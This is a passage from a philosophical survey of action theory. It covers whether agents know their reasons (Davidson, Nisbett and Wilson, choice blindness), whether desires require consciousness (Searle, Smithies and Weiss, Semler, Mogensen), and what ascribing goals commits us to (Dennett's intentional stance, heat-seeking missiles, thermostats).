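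Anscombe and Davidson also disagree about what the agent's knowledge does. In a passage Hunter quotes, Anscombe says that this knowledge gives the descriptions under which what happens is the execution of an intention. For Davidson, the agent's reasons do this. On his view, turning on the light is intentional because of the man's pro attitude and belief, and his awareness of turning it on merely accompanies them.

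On Hunter's reading, the belief in a primary reason must be *general* to help cause the action, because nobody can have a belief about a particular action before it exists. The man at the switch can believe beforehand that flipping it would turn on the light. His awareness of the action is *singular*, a belief about this very flipping. C1 requires a belief that action A has some property, which sounds singular. Davidson even lists "remembering" among the attitudes that meet the condition, although a memory of an action could hardly cause it. Hunter concludes that Davidson conflated the two beliefs in 1963. By 1978 Davidson described the belief in general terms, as the belief that in doing one kind of thing one will, or probably will, be doing another.

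If Davidson required awareness, it is puzzling that he never used this requirement to deal with the nervous climber. The climber may not have noticed his hand opening, so Singularity would be enough to show that he did not act. Hunter admits that he has no completely satisfactory explanation, but he varies the case to show that awareness would not solve the whole problem. In his version, the climber wants to loosen his grip a little to loop the rope round a lower piton. He also wants to be rid of the danger, and knows that letting go would achieve this. The second thought unnerves him and his hand opens, while he believes that he is loosening his grip to move the rope. Hunter doubts that the climber has acted, even though a suitable want and belief caused the movement and he believes that he is loosening his grip.

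Hunter suggests that the want and belief must cause the agent's awareness as well as the movement. This may not be enough, because the awareness might also have a wayward cause. The climber's panic could both open his hand and make him believe, wrongly, that he has decided to let go.

### Stockings, faces and coins

Davidson thought that people were only occasionally wrong about their reasons. Some psychologists have argued that it happens all the time.

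Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) made the best-known case for this in "Telling More Than We Can Know", which reviews earlier work and several of their own experiments. In one, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row, chose the best and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had made any difference when the researchers asked.

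In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named a product of a certain kind, such as a detergent. Pairs like "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. When asked why they had thought of Tide, students tended to say that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the words might have had an effect, about a third agreed.

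Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly lead someone to make it, as an outsider would. Their evidence was that people's reports about what had influenced them often matched the guesses of observers who had only heard the situation described.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) replied that one shopper could not be expected to report an effect that shows up only when researchers compare many people. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that what people say while carrying out a task is more reliable than the explanations they give afterwards. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested that shoppers may have worked along the row from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. In that case, position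 affected the choice only through comparisons that the shoppers knew about.

The stocking study also doesn't show that anyone was wrong about her *reason*, in Davidson's sense. Presumably a shopper chose a pair because she wanted the best one and believed that this was it. The pair's position on the right helped cause that belief, but she saw nothing desirable in the position, so it was a cause she didn't know about and not one of her reasons. Her mistake was in explaining why she found that pair the best.

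Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's explanations by changing the choice they had to explain. Their 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reason. On three trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of cases, or no more than 26 per cent counting those who later said they had suspected something. The others often explained a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

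Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) later found choice blindness outside the laboratory. They had 180 supermarket customers choose between two jams or two teas, then gave them a second sample of the one they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen. The customers noticed no more than a third of the switches. But Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces and had an interviewer help some participants describe in detail how they had made their choice. Those participants detected 80 per cent of the switches.

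Choice blindness shows that someone can sincerely give a reason that did not move him, such as earrings that the face he chose didn't have. A confident explanation is therefore not proof that he knows his reason. But he may have known why he preferred the face when he pointed to it, and then forgotten or put too much trust in the photograph in his hand. Petitmengin's result suggests that people can know more about their choices than they usually bother to find out.

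Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2007) studied motivation more directly. Eighteen people in a brain scanner squeezed a handgrip for money. Before each squeeze, an image of a pound or a penny appeared for 17 to 100 milliseconds, with other images before and after it to make it hard to see. The harder participants squeezed, the more of the pound or penny they kept. They squeezed harder on average for a pound than for a penny, even when the image was too brief for them to report which coin it was. The larger stake also produced more activity in a region at the base of the forebrain that the researchers linked to motivation.

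Erik Bijleveld and colleagues (2009) found something similar in a memory task, where people's pupils widened more for valuable coins they could not consciously see. But it is difficult to show that someone saw nothing. Shanks has argued that if researchers select the participants or trials that score at chance on a test of awareness, some will have scored badly by luck despite having seen something. Lina Skora and colleagues (2021) also could not reproduce a related result from Pessiglione's group, in which people seemed to learn from cues they had not consciously seen.

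Even if we take the result at face value, these people knew that they wanted money and that they were squeezing to get it. What they didn't know was how much was at stake. In Davidson's terms, the unconscious part is closer to the belief than to the pro attitude, since something in them registered the value of the coin and adjusted their effort accordingly. (It is also not obvious that anyone has a separate reason for squeezing at one strength and not a slightly lower one.)

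### A wish she doesn't know about

None of these experiments shows an unconscious wish that was someone's reason for acting, so the best examples still come from ordinary life. Suppose Priya takes her firm's files to the Leeds office every fortnight. A courier could do it, but she says she likes to be helpful. Her friends notice that she always goes when Tom is there and finds a reason to postpone the trip when he is away. If they suggested that she was going to see Tom, she would sincerely deny it. A year later, she realises that she was going to see him.

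It seems Priya wanted to see Tom, believed going to Leeds on those days would let her see him, and went because of this want and belief. Her wish satisfies C1 and C2. It also explains her choice of days, which wanting to be helpful does not. So if an unconscious wish can both cause an action and rationalize it, an agent need not know about the wish that moves her. Velleman's quarrel with his friend is a similar case, and Davidson allowed that the poisoner might be wrong about which motive made him act.

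Priya's case is compatible with Singularity. She knows that she is going to Leeds and that she will see Tom there, but she doesn't know that she is going in order to see him. Whether she *intentionally* sees him is harder to say. If an action is intentional under the description that the agent wanted it to satisfy, she does. But if someone asked her why she was seeing Tom, she would say that he happened to be in the office, which is what people say about things they are not doing intentionally. Either way, she goes to Leeds intentionally and does not know one of her reasons for going.

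Someone might reply that Priya's wish counts as a reason only because she could come to know about it. Davidson said that a primary reason shows what there was to be said for an action *from the agent's point of view*, and it is hard to see how a wish could belong to her point of view if she could never recognise it. If her friends had discovered only that a smell in the station sent her to the Leeds platform, they would have found a cause of her going but not a reason for it.

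This is plausible for Priya, but it is unclear how much her later discovery contributes. If she had died before she realised anything, or had been too proud for any evidence to persuade her, her wish would still have led her to choose the days when Tom was there, and it would still make sense of that choice. The smell is not a reason because it has no content that shows anything desirable about going to Leeds, and her knowing all about it would not give it any.

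A weaker form of the reply requires only that the agent *in general* know her reasons, whether or not she knows this one. This fits Davidson's view that a person generally knows what she wants and believes without the clues that other people need. If someone's account of her reasons never had anything to do with what she did, we might doubt that she understood the word "reason", but we might still accept that she wanted things if she kept adjusting what she did to get them. Anscombe required more self-knowledge of an agent than Davidson did, but even she was willing to say that a cat crouching in the grass is stalking a bird, although the cat can't express any knowledge of what it is doing.

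## Whether a pro attitude requires experience

Priya did not know that she wanted to see Tom, but she was conscious, and presumably she enjoyed seeing him. A being without phenomenal consciousness would never enjoy or feel anything, but it is harder to say whether it could want something.

People can want something without feeling that want all the time. A father who works nights to pay for his daughter's schooling still wants her to be educated when he isn't thinking about her, and a medical student still wants to be a doctor while she is asleep. A more plausible claim is that only a being with the *capacity* for experience can want anything. This allows for the sleeping student but rules out anything that can't have experiences.

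John Searle defended a claim of this kind by asking what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another. Smithies and Weiss reached a similar conclusion about desire by asking how desires give people reasons.

### Searle's connection principle

In "Consciousness, Explanatory Inversion, and Cognitive Science" (1990) and *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle argued for the *connection principle*, which holds that an unconscious state has content of its own only if it could in principle become conscious. The words "of its own" exclude cases like the lawn that people call thirsty. They don't believe the lawn has any attitude toward water, only that it behaves somewhat *as if* it had one.

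Searle's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A genuine want, unlike the lawn's "thirst", has content of its own.
2. A state with content of its own represents its object in some particular way. A man who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O.
3. Facts about the man's behaviour and his brain, described from the outside, do not settle in which way he represents what he wants.
4. While a want is unconscious, there is nothing to it except facts about the brain.
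5. So an unconscious want can be a want for water, and not for H₂O, only because the brain state could cause a conscious thought or experience of wanting water.

In a being that could never be conscious, no state could cause such a thought, so the being would have no genuine wants.

The claim about water and H₂O resembles the point that Galileo might not have thought of the earth as the third planet from the sun. The claim that outside facts do not settle how someone thinks of what he wants is far more controversial. Suppose the man walks past a bottle labelled "H₂O", asks for water, and goes back for the bottle when told what the label means. This is good evidence that he wanted water under the name "water". Searle could say that the same behaviour fits other hypotheses, such as that he wanted H₂O all along but distrusted the label. But further behaviour would count for or against that hypothesis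 too. A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, would say that the man's whole pattern of behaviour and inference settles what he wants, whereas Searle assumes in his argument that it does not.

It is also unclear how the capacity to cause a conscious thought could make the man's want a want for water. While he isn't thinking about water, this capacity is itself a feature of his brain. If the other features of his brain can't make his want a want for water, we need a reason to think this one can. Searle might answer that this one is different because it is a capacity to produce something subjective. But then we need a reason to think that a capacity to produce the right inferences and behaviour would not do just as well.

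The words "in principle" are a problem too. Searle allowed that repression or brain damage might keep a want from becoming conscious. This is sensible, since Priya might have been too proud ever to admit that she wanted to see Tom. But if a want can count as accessible when its owner will never have access to it, we need to know which obstacles would make a want inaccessible. If a surgeon could connect a deeply unconscious process to the parts of the brain involved in experience, it is not obvious whether that process was accessible in principle all along.

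Mogensen considers it the mainstream view that wants and beliefs need no such connection with consciousness, though he acknowledges that the question is controversial.

### Reasons that a person can find by reflection

Smithies and Weiss's argument starts from reasons for action. They hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it is rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has it. They call this the *reflective access constraint*. With the constraint included, Smithies and Weiss argue in roughly this way:

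1. A person has a reason to do something only if it is rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has it.
2. Basic desires give a person reasons for action without needing support from any further reason.
3. Only affective experiences, such as feelings of attraction and aversion, and dispositions to have them, can give her reasons of this kind.
4. So every basic desire is an affective experience or a disposition to have affective experiences.

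They define affective experiences as conscious, so on this view a being with no consciousness has no basic desires. A person can still have a desire without feeling it at the time. A woman who can't stand tomatoes has a reason to leave them out of her salad, even if she is deep in conversation while she fills her plate, because she would feel revulsion if she thought about eating them.

Smithies and Weiss support the reflective access constraint with a case from the philosopher Ned Block. A man has a blind area in his visual field, but unconscious vision reliably gives him true beliefs about what is there. If he has no evidence that he is reliable, he seems to have no reason to believe that there is an X in the blind area. They reach their view about affective experience by ruling out the alternatives. The radio man's disposition to turn on radios does not seem, on reflection, to count in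 favour of turning them on. A person who sees that someone is suffering, but feels nothing about it, has a reason to help only if she also has reason to believe that relieving suffering is good. A belief that something is good needs reasons of its own.

All of this concerns *normative* reasons, which count in favour of an action, not *explanatory* reasons, which explain why someone did it. A man's resentment of an interviewer, for example, can explain why he turns down a job without counting in favour of turning it down. Smithies and Weiss say they are asking what the radio man should do, not why he does it.

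Davidson's conditions C1 and C2 are about why people act. Smithies and Weiss grant that a state can move someone to act without any affective experience. They describe an "affective zombie", a creature without affective experiences whose states move it to act just as ours move us.

Davidson also wanted a primary reason to justify the action, if only weakly, from the agent's point of view. Someone might object that this requires experience, but such justification is still part of explaining the action and doesn't seem to require a feeling. A woman who keeps a tedious promise sees something to be said for keeping it, even if the prospect doesn't attract her. A being without experience might have a point of view if that consists of what the being believes and favours. If having a point of view means that there is something it is like to be that being, it lacks one by definition, but we would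 then need a further argument that acting for a reason requires a point of view in this sense.

The example of the man who drinks the can of paint shows how much the two projects differ. Smithies and Weiss think his yen gives him a normative reason to drink it, though a much weaker one than his reason to avoid being sick. Davidson needs only the more modest claim that the man's yen makes sense of his drinking the paint.

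### A taste for saucers of mud

In *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?* (*Ratio*, 2020), Shaw points out that "desire" in its broadest sense means any state of motivation, and treats Davidson's "pro attitude" as another name for this. So some pro attitudes may not involve feeling, even if every desire in some narrower sense does.

Shaw objects that the way an attraction feels does not explain why it is rational to act on it. Suppose a device in a man's brain disrupts the mechanisms that normally produce his attractions, and he becomes attracted to acquiring saucers of mud. The attraction feels like any other. If the feeling were enough, it would be rational for him to get some mud, provided nothing counted against it, but Shaw thinks it would not be. Addiction may be a real example, since some drugs interfere with the dopamine system and produce strong attractions that have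 less and less to do with what the addict expects to enjoy.

Pain seems different. If damaged nerves give a woman a pain in her leg, the way it feels gives her a reason to take a painkiller, even though nothing is wrong with the leg. Shaw concludes that attractions must get their rational importance from something other than how they feel.

Shaw suggests that they get it from their function, drawing on Peter Railton's account of desire. Seeing someone drink a cold beer may attract a thirsty man to the idea of having one. The attraction motivates him to buy a beer and leads him to expect that he will like it. If the beer disappoints him, he will be less motivated next time. When these mechanisms work normally, they tend to guide people toward things that are good for them, so it is usually rational to follow them. In the man who is attracted to mud, they are no longer working normally.

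Shaw uses the same idea against Ruth Chang, who argues that a feeling of attraction can itself be a reason. Chang imagines a donkey who is choosing between two identical bales of hay and simply feels like having the one on the left. If he goes to the right instead, his choice is puzzling, and Chang thinks this is because he has ignored a reason. Shaw replies that the choice may be puzzling only because it suggests that something in the donkey's mind is not working properly. It would also be puzzling if someone believed that P, and that P implies Q, but did not conclude that Q.

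The case of the mud is not decisive. Smithies and Weiss already accept that the paint drinker has a reason to drink paint, so they could say that the other man has a reason to acquire mud. They think basic desires can't be irrational, any more than perceptions can. But Shaw's alternative matters here because attracting a creature to something, forming an expectation and adjusting to the result are all things one can describe without mentioning experience. (Shaw does not claim that unconscious creatures could do them.)

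### Acting without any experience

Functional accounts of desire provide the most direct case against requiring consciousness. The dispositional account, for example, does not mention feelings at all.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) uses accounts of this kind to argue that a being without phenomenal consciousness could act intentionally. Semler imagines a sophisticated robot that can have any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. The robot would still have *access consciousness*, so its reasoning, memory and other systems could use the information in its mental states. On the standard causal theory, intentional action requires beliefs, desires and perhaps intentions that cause behaviour in the right way. Semler argues that none of these states has to involve experience.

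Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country helps explain why she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to have that belief. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. She need not feel anything about the marker, or about her more distant goal of sharing her knowledge. Ambre's arm may feel heavy when she raises it, but that feeling is not her intention to raise it. Semler adds that the most popular theories of belief do not mention experience either. They define belief in terms of internal representations, patterns of behaviour, or causal relations among mental states.

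These examples show that a person can have a want that she does not feel. But Thea is conscious, and Searle could say that her want for the marker counts as a want only because she could become conscious of it. Smithies and Weiss could say that her desire to share her knowledge depends on a disposition to feel attracted to doing so. Examples involving conscious people cannot show whether those people would still have wants if they lost the capacity for experience. To answer that question, Semler has to rely on the functional theories themselves.

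Semler also says that only pleasure-based theories of desire explicitly link desire to experience. Semler objects to these theories that if getting what one wants *causes* pleasure, the pleasure is distinct from the desire. But Smithies and Weiss's theory also links desire to experience, and it concerns attraction, which they distinguish from pleasure, so Semler's objection doesn't refute it.

Still, Semler seems to be right that a theory like Davidson's does not require a being to have experience in order to have pro attitudes. The theory says that pro attitudes help cause and explain actions, and nobody has shown that only a being with experience could have states that do this. A being could also fail to act intentionally for reasons other than a lack of experience. Semler argues in a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), that existing AI systems fail to act intentionally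 because they lack mental states, not because they lack consciousness.

### Unseen faces and a lemon-lime drink

Even feelings such as liking and fear may sometimes occur unconsciously. In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) tested whether faces people could not consciously see would change how they responded to a drink.

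In their first study, 39 students rated how thirsty they were and then judged whether faces with neutral expressions on a screen were male or female. Before each face, the researchers flashed another one for 16 milliseconds. After a set of neutral flashes to provide a baseline, each student got eight flashes of happy, neutral or angry faces. The students then poured themselves a lemon-lime drink and drank as much as they liked. Some students rated their mood before pouring and drinking, and others afterward.

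The unseen faces made a large difference to thirsty students:

| Faces flashed | Amount poured (ml) | Amount drunk (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 | 12 |
| Neutral | 58 | 29 |
| Happy | 79 | 46 |

These amounts are estimates from a statistical model for students whose thirst was one standard deviation above average. The faces did not significantly change how pleasant the students said they felt, and thirsty students' ratings were slightly lower after happy faces than after angry ones. In a test of whether they could recognise the flashed faces, the students were right 51.6 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

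In a second study, 29 students took a single sip of the drink. Among those who rated it straight away, thirsty students were willing to pay an estimated 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. A 20-item mood questionnaire again showed no significant effect. Winkielman and colleagues concluded that an affective reaction can change what people do even when they don't feel it.

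The effects appeared only in thirsty people, and the samples were small. Later in each study, the researchers switched to faces with the opposite expression and found no significant effect. They suggest the students may have become used to the faces. In the second study, the effect on price also disappeared when students filled in the mood questionnaire before rating the drink. Some philosophers suspect that the faces did change how people felt, but too slightly or briefly for them to notice.

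Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, ran a similar experiment with 50 students. They flashed faces for 10 milliseconds to some students and showed them for 200 milliseconds, long enough to see, to others. Students again drank more after happy faces than angry ones, and the difference between seen and unseen faces was not statistically significant. The faces did not significantly change reported mood either, but Winkielman and Gogolushko call the conclusion that they had no effect on mood "very tentative", because showing no effect would take a much larger sample. The scales may also miss mild changes in feeling, since reported mood did not change even when students could see the faces.

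If the experiments' results hold up, they support the idea that affect and the feeling of it are separable. But even if the participants had unconscious affective reactions, the experiments do not show that a being with no experience could have them, because the participants were conscious and the effect depended on a thirst they could report.

### Whether fulfilled desires are good for their owner

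Whether an unconscious being can want things also matters for ethics. On one theory of welfare, a person's life goes well in so far as she gets what she wants. Peter Singer once accepted this theory while holding that only beings that can feel pleasure or pain have any welfare. Shelly Kagan (2019) and Gwen Bradford (2022) argue that these views do not fit together. As Mogensen presents it, their argument is this:

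1. It is good for a being to have its desires fulfilled.
2. A being with no capacity for consciousness can have desires, and these can be fulfilled.
3. If something can be good for a being, it is a *welfare subject*, which means that its life can go better or worse for it.
4. So a being with no capacity for consciousness can be a welfare subject.

The argument works even if getting what one wants is only one of several things that make a life go well.

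The argument also seems to apply to companies. People often say that companies want things, and some philosophers think this is literally true. But it is hard to believe that a company matters for its own sake, and Mogensen remarks that we do not feel sympathy for Samsung. One might conclude that the argument contains a mistake. For example, perhaps a being benefits from getting what it wants only if its life can already go well or badly for some other reason, such as its ability to suffer.

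Mogensen instead thinks the argument goes wrong by using "desire" in two senses. An unconscious being could plausibly have behavioural desires, but fulfilling a merely behavioural desire does not make anyone better off, as the example of the last slice of pizza suggested. Fulfilling an attitudinal desire more plausibly does, but it is much less obvious that an unconscious being could have one.

Eden Lin argues that an attitudinal desire consists partly in feeling a certain way about its object, so that on this version of the theory only conscious beings can be welfare subjects. Mogensen agrees that an attitudinal desire requires positive affect, or at least a disposition to it, but doubts that the subject has to feel it. Besides the experiments with unseen faces, he mentions a driver who struggles to control her car and realises how frightened she was only after she has stopped, when she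 sees how hard her nails have dug into the steering wheel. Lin could reply that she felt the fear all along but had no attention to spare for it.

Mogensen also discusses Kagan's example of a planet of robots that make art and have families but have no conscious experiences. A scientist captures a small robot to cut it open, and its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to continue, because the robots are agents with preferences about their own lives. Mogensen agrees it would be wrong but thinks the robots' apparent emotions explain our reaction, since companies have preferences too and nobody is horrified when one is broken up. He admits that we should not rely heavily on this case, because it is difficult to imagine a mother pleading desperately while also imagining that she feels nothing.

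Mogensen's conclusion is therefore narrower than Kagan's and Bradford's. He is fairly confident that fulfilling a desire is good for its owner only if the desire involves something like positive emotion, and he gives only modest credence to the idea that unfelt emotion would be enough. That idea might matter for flies, which may not be conscious. When researchers repeatedly showed flies an overhead shape that mimicked an approaching predator, the flies moved and hopped more with each repetition and took tens of seconds to settle down. The anti-anxiety drug diazepam also makes flies more willing to explore open spaces. Mogensen thinks that if these are signs of an emotion like fear, flies might have a welfare even if they feel nothing.

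David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. They may still want to advance science and help others, so they seem to have pro attitudes in Davidson's sense. Mogensen thinks that if they really have no affect, getting what they want does not benefit them, but that killing them may still be wrong. Chalmers thinks killing them would be monstrous because they are conscious.

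Shepherd (2024) argues in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* that this explanation is unstable. A creature whose only experience was of slight brightness would be conscious, but it does not seem to matter morally, and adding more neutral experiences would not obviously change that. If Vulcans matter because they have goals and think in sophisticated ways, an unconscious being could also have goals and think in those ways. Jonathan Birch suggests that Vulcans matter because they consciously register whether their goals are succeeding. Shepherd replies that it is unclear why the registering has to be conscious. But if having goals and registering their success is enough, the worry about companies returns, because a company can have a sales target and record whether it meets it.

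## What ascribing a goal commits us to

A heat-seeking missile turns when the aircraft ahead of it turns. An observer who knows nothing about missiles might say that it wants to destroy the aircraft and believes that turning will help. This explanation fits everything the observer sees and lets them predict the next turn. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson grants that the observer might be justified in giving it, since they might have no other. But he thinks the observer is wrong, because the lack of a better explanation does not make this one true.

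A better explanation is that the missile moves as it does because the engineers who built it wanted to destroy aircraft and believed that a thing moving in this way would do so. This explanation still cites beliefs and desires, but they are the engineers'. It also doesn't imply that the missile has the potential for the rich pattern of behaviour that, in Davidson's view, anything with propositional attitudes must have.

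The point about richness seems to matter more than the point about engineers. A trainer who wants to catch burglars may teach a dog to catch them. Her wants explain much of what the dog does, but they don't show that the dog wants nothing. Davidson declines to say whether a computer's origin is the only thing that keeps it from being rational. The missile's narrow range of behavior counts against ascribing a goal to it. If the pilot drops a flare, an early heat-seeking missile follows the flare. The observer could say that the missile mistook the flare for the aircraft, but nothing in its behavior distinguishes that mistake from simply steering toward heat.

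### Goals without pro attitudes

It still seems true that the missile turned left in order to reach the aircraft. Saying this ascribes a goal to the missile, which means describing it as acting to bring about some outcome, whether or not it has a mind. The description implies that the missile would have turned right if the aircraft had gone right.

William James illustrated this in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If you put a card between a magnet and some iron filings, the filings press against the card and stay there. If you build a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo finds a way over or round it. The missile is somewhere in between, since it follows a swerving aircraft but would fly straight into a hill in its way.

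A pro attitude requires more than homing in on a target. What a person wants depends on how she thinks of it, and her other wants can outweigh it. A fighter pilot who wants to shoot down an aircraft may hold her fire when she learns that it is carrying passengers. A heat-seeking missile has no other wants that could hold it back, and it is hard to see what would make it true that the missile was pursuing the aircraft and not just the hottest thing ahead.

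Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* offers a way to separate goals from pro attitudes. Some philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan and Rowland Stout, explain actions by impersonal facts about how things should be or have been. Others, such as Davidson and Velleman, explain them by mental states. Butterfill argues that these are two models of explanation, neither of which fits every case, rather than rival accounts of one thing. If he is right, we can say what the missile's turn was for without attributing any mental state to the missile, and Davidson can accept this without giving up his account of what people do.

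### Triangles, circles and infants

People ascribe goals readily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living things, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another. Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and nearly all took the large triangle to be some kind of bully.

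Presumably none of the students believed that a triangle could be angry. The experiment shows that people naturally use the language of goals and feelings to describe things that move in certain ways, but they can do so without believing that those things have minds.

György Gergely and colleagues (1995) studied twelve-month-old infants, who can't describe what they see. The study relied on infants looking less at a scene as they get used to it and longer at something unexpected. One group repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a block to reach a larger circle. The researchers then removed the block and showed the infants two new scenes. In one, the small circle jumped as before, though there was nothing to jump over. In the other, it went straight to the larger circle, which the infants had never seen it do. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump. A second group had first watched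 the same jump with the block out of the way, so the jump had never served a purpose, and these infants showed no such difference.

The result suggests that the first group expected the circle to take the most direct route available. The paper is titled "Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age", but the infants need not have attributed any beliefs or desires. They could have formed this expectation by connecting an outcome, an obstacle and an efficient way past it. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra later argued for this more modest reading, on which infants begin with a *teleological stance* and only afterwards learn to explain actions by mental states.

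*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations of our readiness to ascribe goals. One, from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that evolution favoured creatures that detect too many agents, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than failing to notice a real one. If this is right, our strong impression that something has a goal is poor evidence that it has a mind. It isn't evidence against a mind either, since the same tendency operates when we watch other people.

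### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we work out its behaviour from its physical make-up. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as its designers intended, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose, then predict that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Dennett thought that this third strategy explains what beliefs and desires are.

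Dennett's favourite example is a chess-playing computer. Its circuits and program are both too complicated for an opponent to use to predict its moves, but she can predict them quite well by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen.

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. On this view, ascribing a desire seems to commit us to very little. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds hints in the paper that such talk is convenient but strictly speaking false, even about people. By the end of the decade, Dennett held the bolder view that believing something is nothing more than being a system that the intentional strategy reliably predicts, and having that belief in the most predictive interpretation. Freire and colleagues describe the intentional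 stance as a practical strategy with no implications about what the thing is really like. This describes the strategy fairly, and anyone can use it that way, but it leaves out Dennett's later account of belief.

Byrne attributes a similar view to Davidson, who wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs and meanings "is all there is to learn". The view, which is usually called interpretationism, denies that there could be a gap between the attitudes someone has and those that an ideal interpreter would attribute. Byrne states it for belief, and for pro attitudes it becomes:

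- **Interpretationism:** S has a pro attitude toward actions that are F if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that attitude to S.

We have to suppose that the interpreter doesn't start out knowing S's attitudes, or the view would be trivial. Someone who holds this view can still say that the man watching the missile is wrong, even though his interpretation works well, because he is far from fully informed. He has seen only a few turns, and an ideal interpreter would also know what the missile does when there are flares and hills.

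Interpretationism allows that more than behaviour may matter. Christopher Peacocke imagined a computer on Mars controlling a human body whose brain has been removed. The computer looks up what a typical human would do after any given history and stimulation, so the body behaves just like a person, but Peacocke thinks it has no beliefs or desires. If he is right, we can let the interpreter know about the computer before she judges. Byrne doubts that Peacocke is right, since it shouldn't matter whether the computer is on Mars or inside the skull. He also notes that neither Dennett nor Davidson thought the interpreter needed to look inside anyone's head.

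According to Byrne, Dennett and Davidson have different interpreters in mind. Dennett's interpreter uses the same methods we all use, but never misapplies them or misses anything. She might study films of you from every angle, noting when your ears go red. Davidson's interpreter is more like a scientist in a completely unfamiliar country, who must work out what people mean, believe and want all at once, starting from the circumstances in which they produce certain sentences. Davidson's account therefore involves speech from the start, and he also argued separately that thought requires language.

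Davidson also requires an interpretation to do more than predict, because he thought a pro attitude helps to cause the action it explains (C2). Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity, which are useful and legitimate in physics but are not parts of an object that push other parts around. If we say that a dog dug up the garden because it wanted a bone, Davidson's view commits us to a claim about what caused the digging, while Dennett's commits us to the claim that the digging belongs to a pattern we can predict by treating the dog as wanting a bone.

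### The thermostat

Dennett's view seems to imply that far too many things have goals. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder than that and that turning on the boiler will help. We can even predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it wants to.

Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the intentional stance. He accepts that the thermostat has minimal beliefs and says that it differs from us in degree. An ordinary thermostat's "beliefs" have hardly any content, because the same device, attached to a float in a tank, would regulate the water level without any internal change. If we gave it eyes to see whether people are shivering, a way to order fuel and the ability to check whether a window is open, each addition would reduce the number of other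 things its states could be about. Dennett thinks that further additions would eventually produce something that clearly represents its surroundings, but that there is no particular moment at which it starts to.

Dennett had to explain why the intentional stance is more than a shortcut for people who don't know enough physics. He imagined Martians who can predict everything human beings do from the motions of their particles. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares. But the stockbroker could have placed the same order through countless other movements, such as speaking into a telephone or signing a form, with the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see what these movements have in common would have missed something real.

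This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that beliefs and desires are merely useful fictions, but it is less clear whether it helps with simple things like the missile. Countless other flight paths would have ended at the same aircraft, so Dennett should presumably say that the missile has very minimal beliefs and desires. On his view, the uninformed observer overstates what is true of the missile but is not completely wrong.

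Jonathan Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* tries to say why explanations by beliefs and desires explain anything, without first settling whether they are causal. His earlier book *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) suggested a stricter test, roughly that we should explain a thing's behaviour by its goals only if no single mechanism accounts for all the behaviour that the goal explains. The missile fails this test because one mechanism, which points the fins toward heat, accounts for every turn it makes, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. It is much harder to find one mechanism behind everything a cat does when it gets at some fish by climbing, waiting or stealing. Bennett's test gives sensible results, but they depend on how we count mechanisms, and a neuroscientist might one day describe the cat's brain as a single very complicated one.

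### Between mere behaviour and intentional action

Davidson and Dennett disagree about whether there is anything between having no attitudes and having the full set. Davidson thought that attitudes come only in large, logically connected groups. Strasser and Wilby illustrate this in *The AI-Stance* with someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee. She must understand what pouring is, and believe that coffee is a liquid and that liquids can be poured. Without such beliefs, it is no longer clear that we can describe her as intending to pour coffee.

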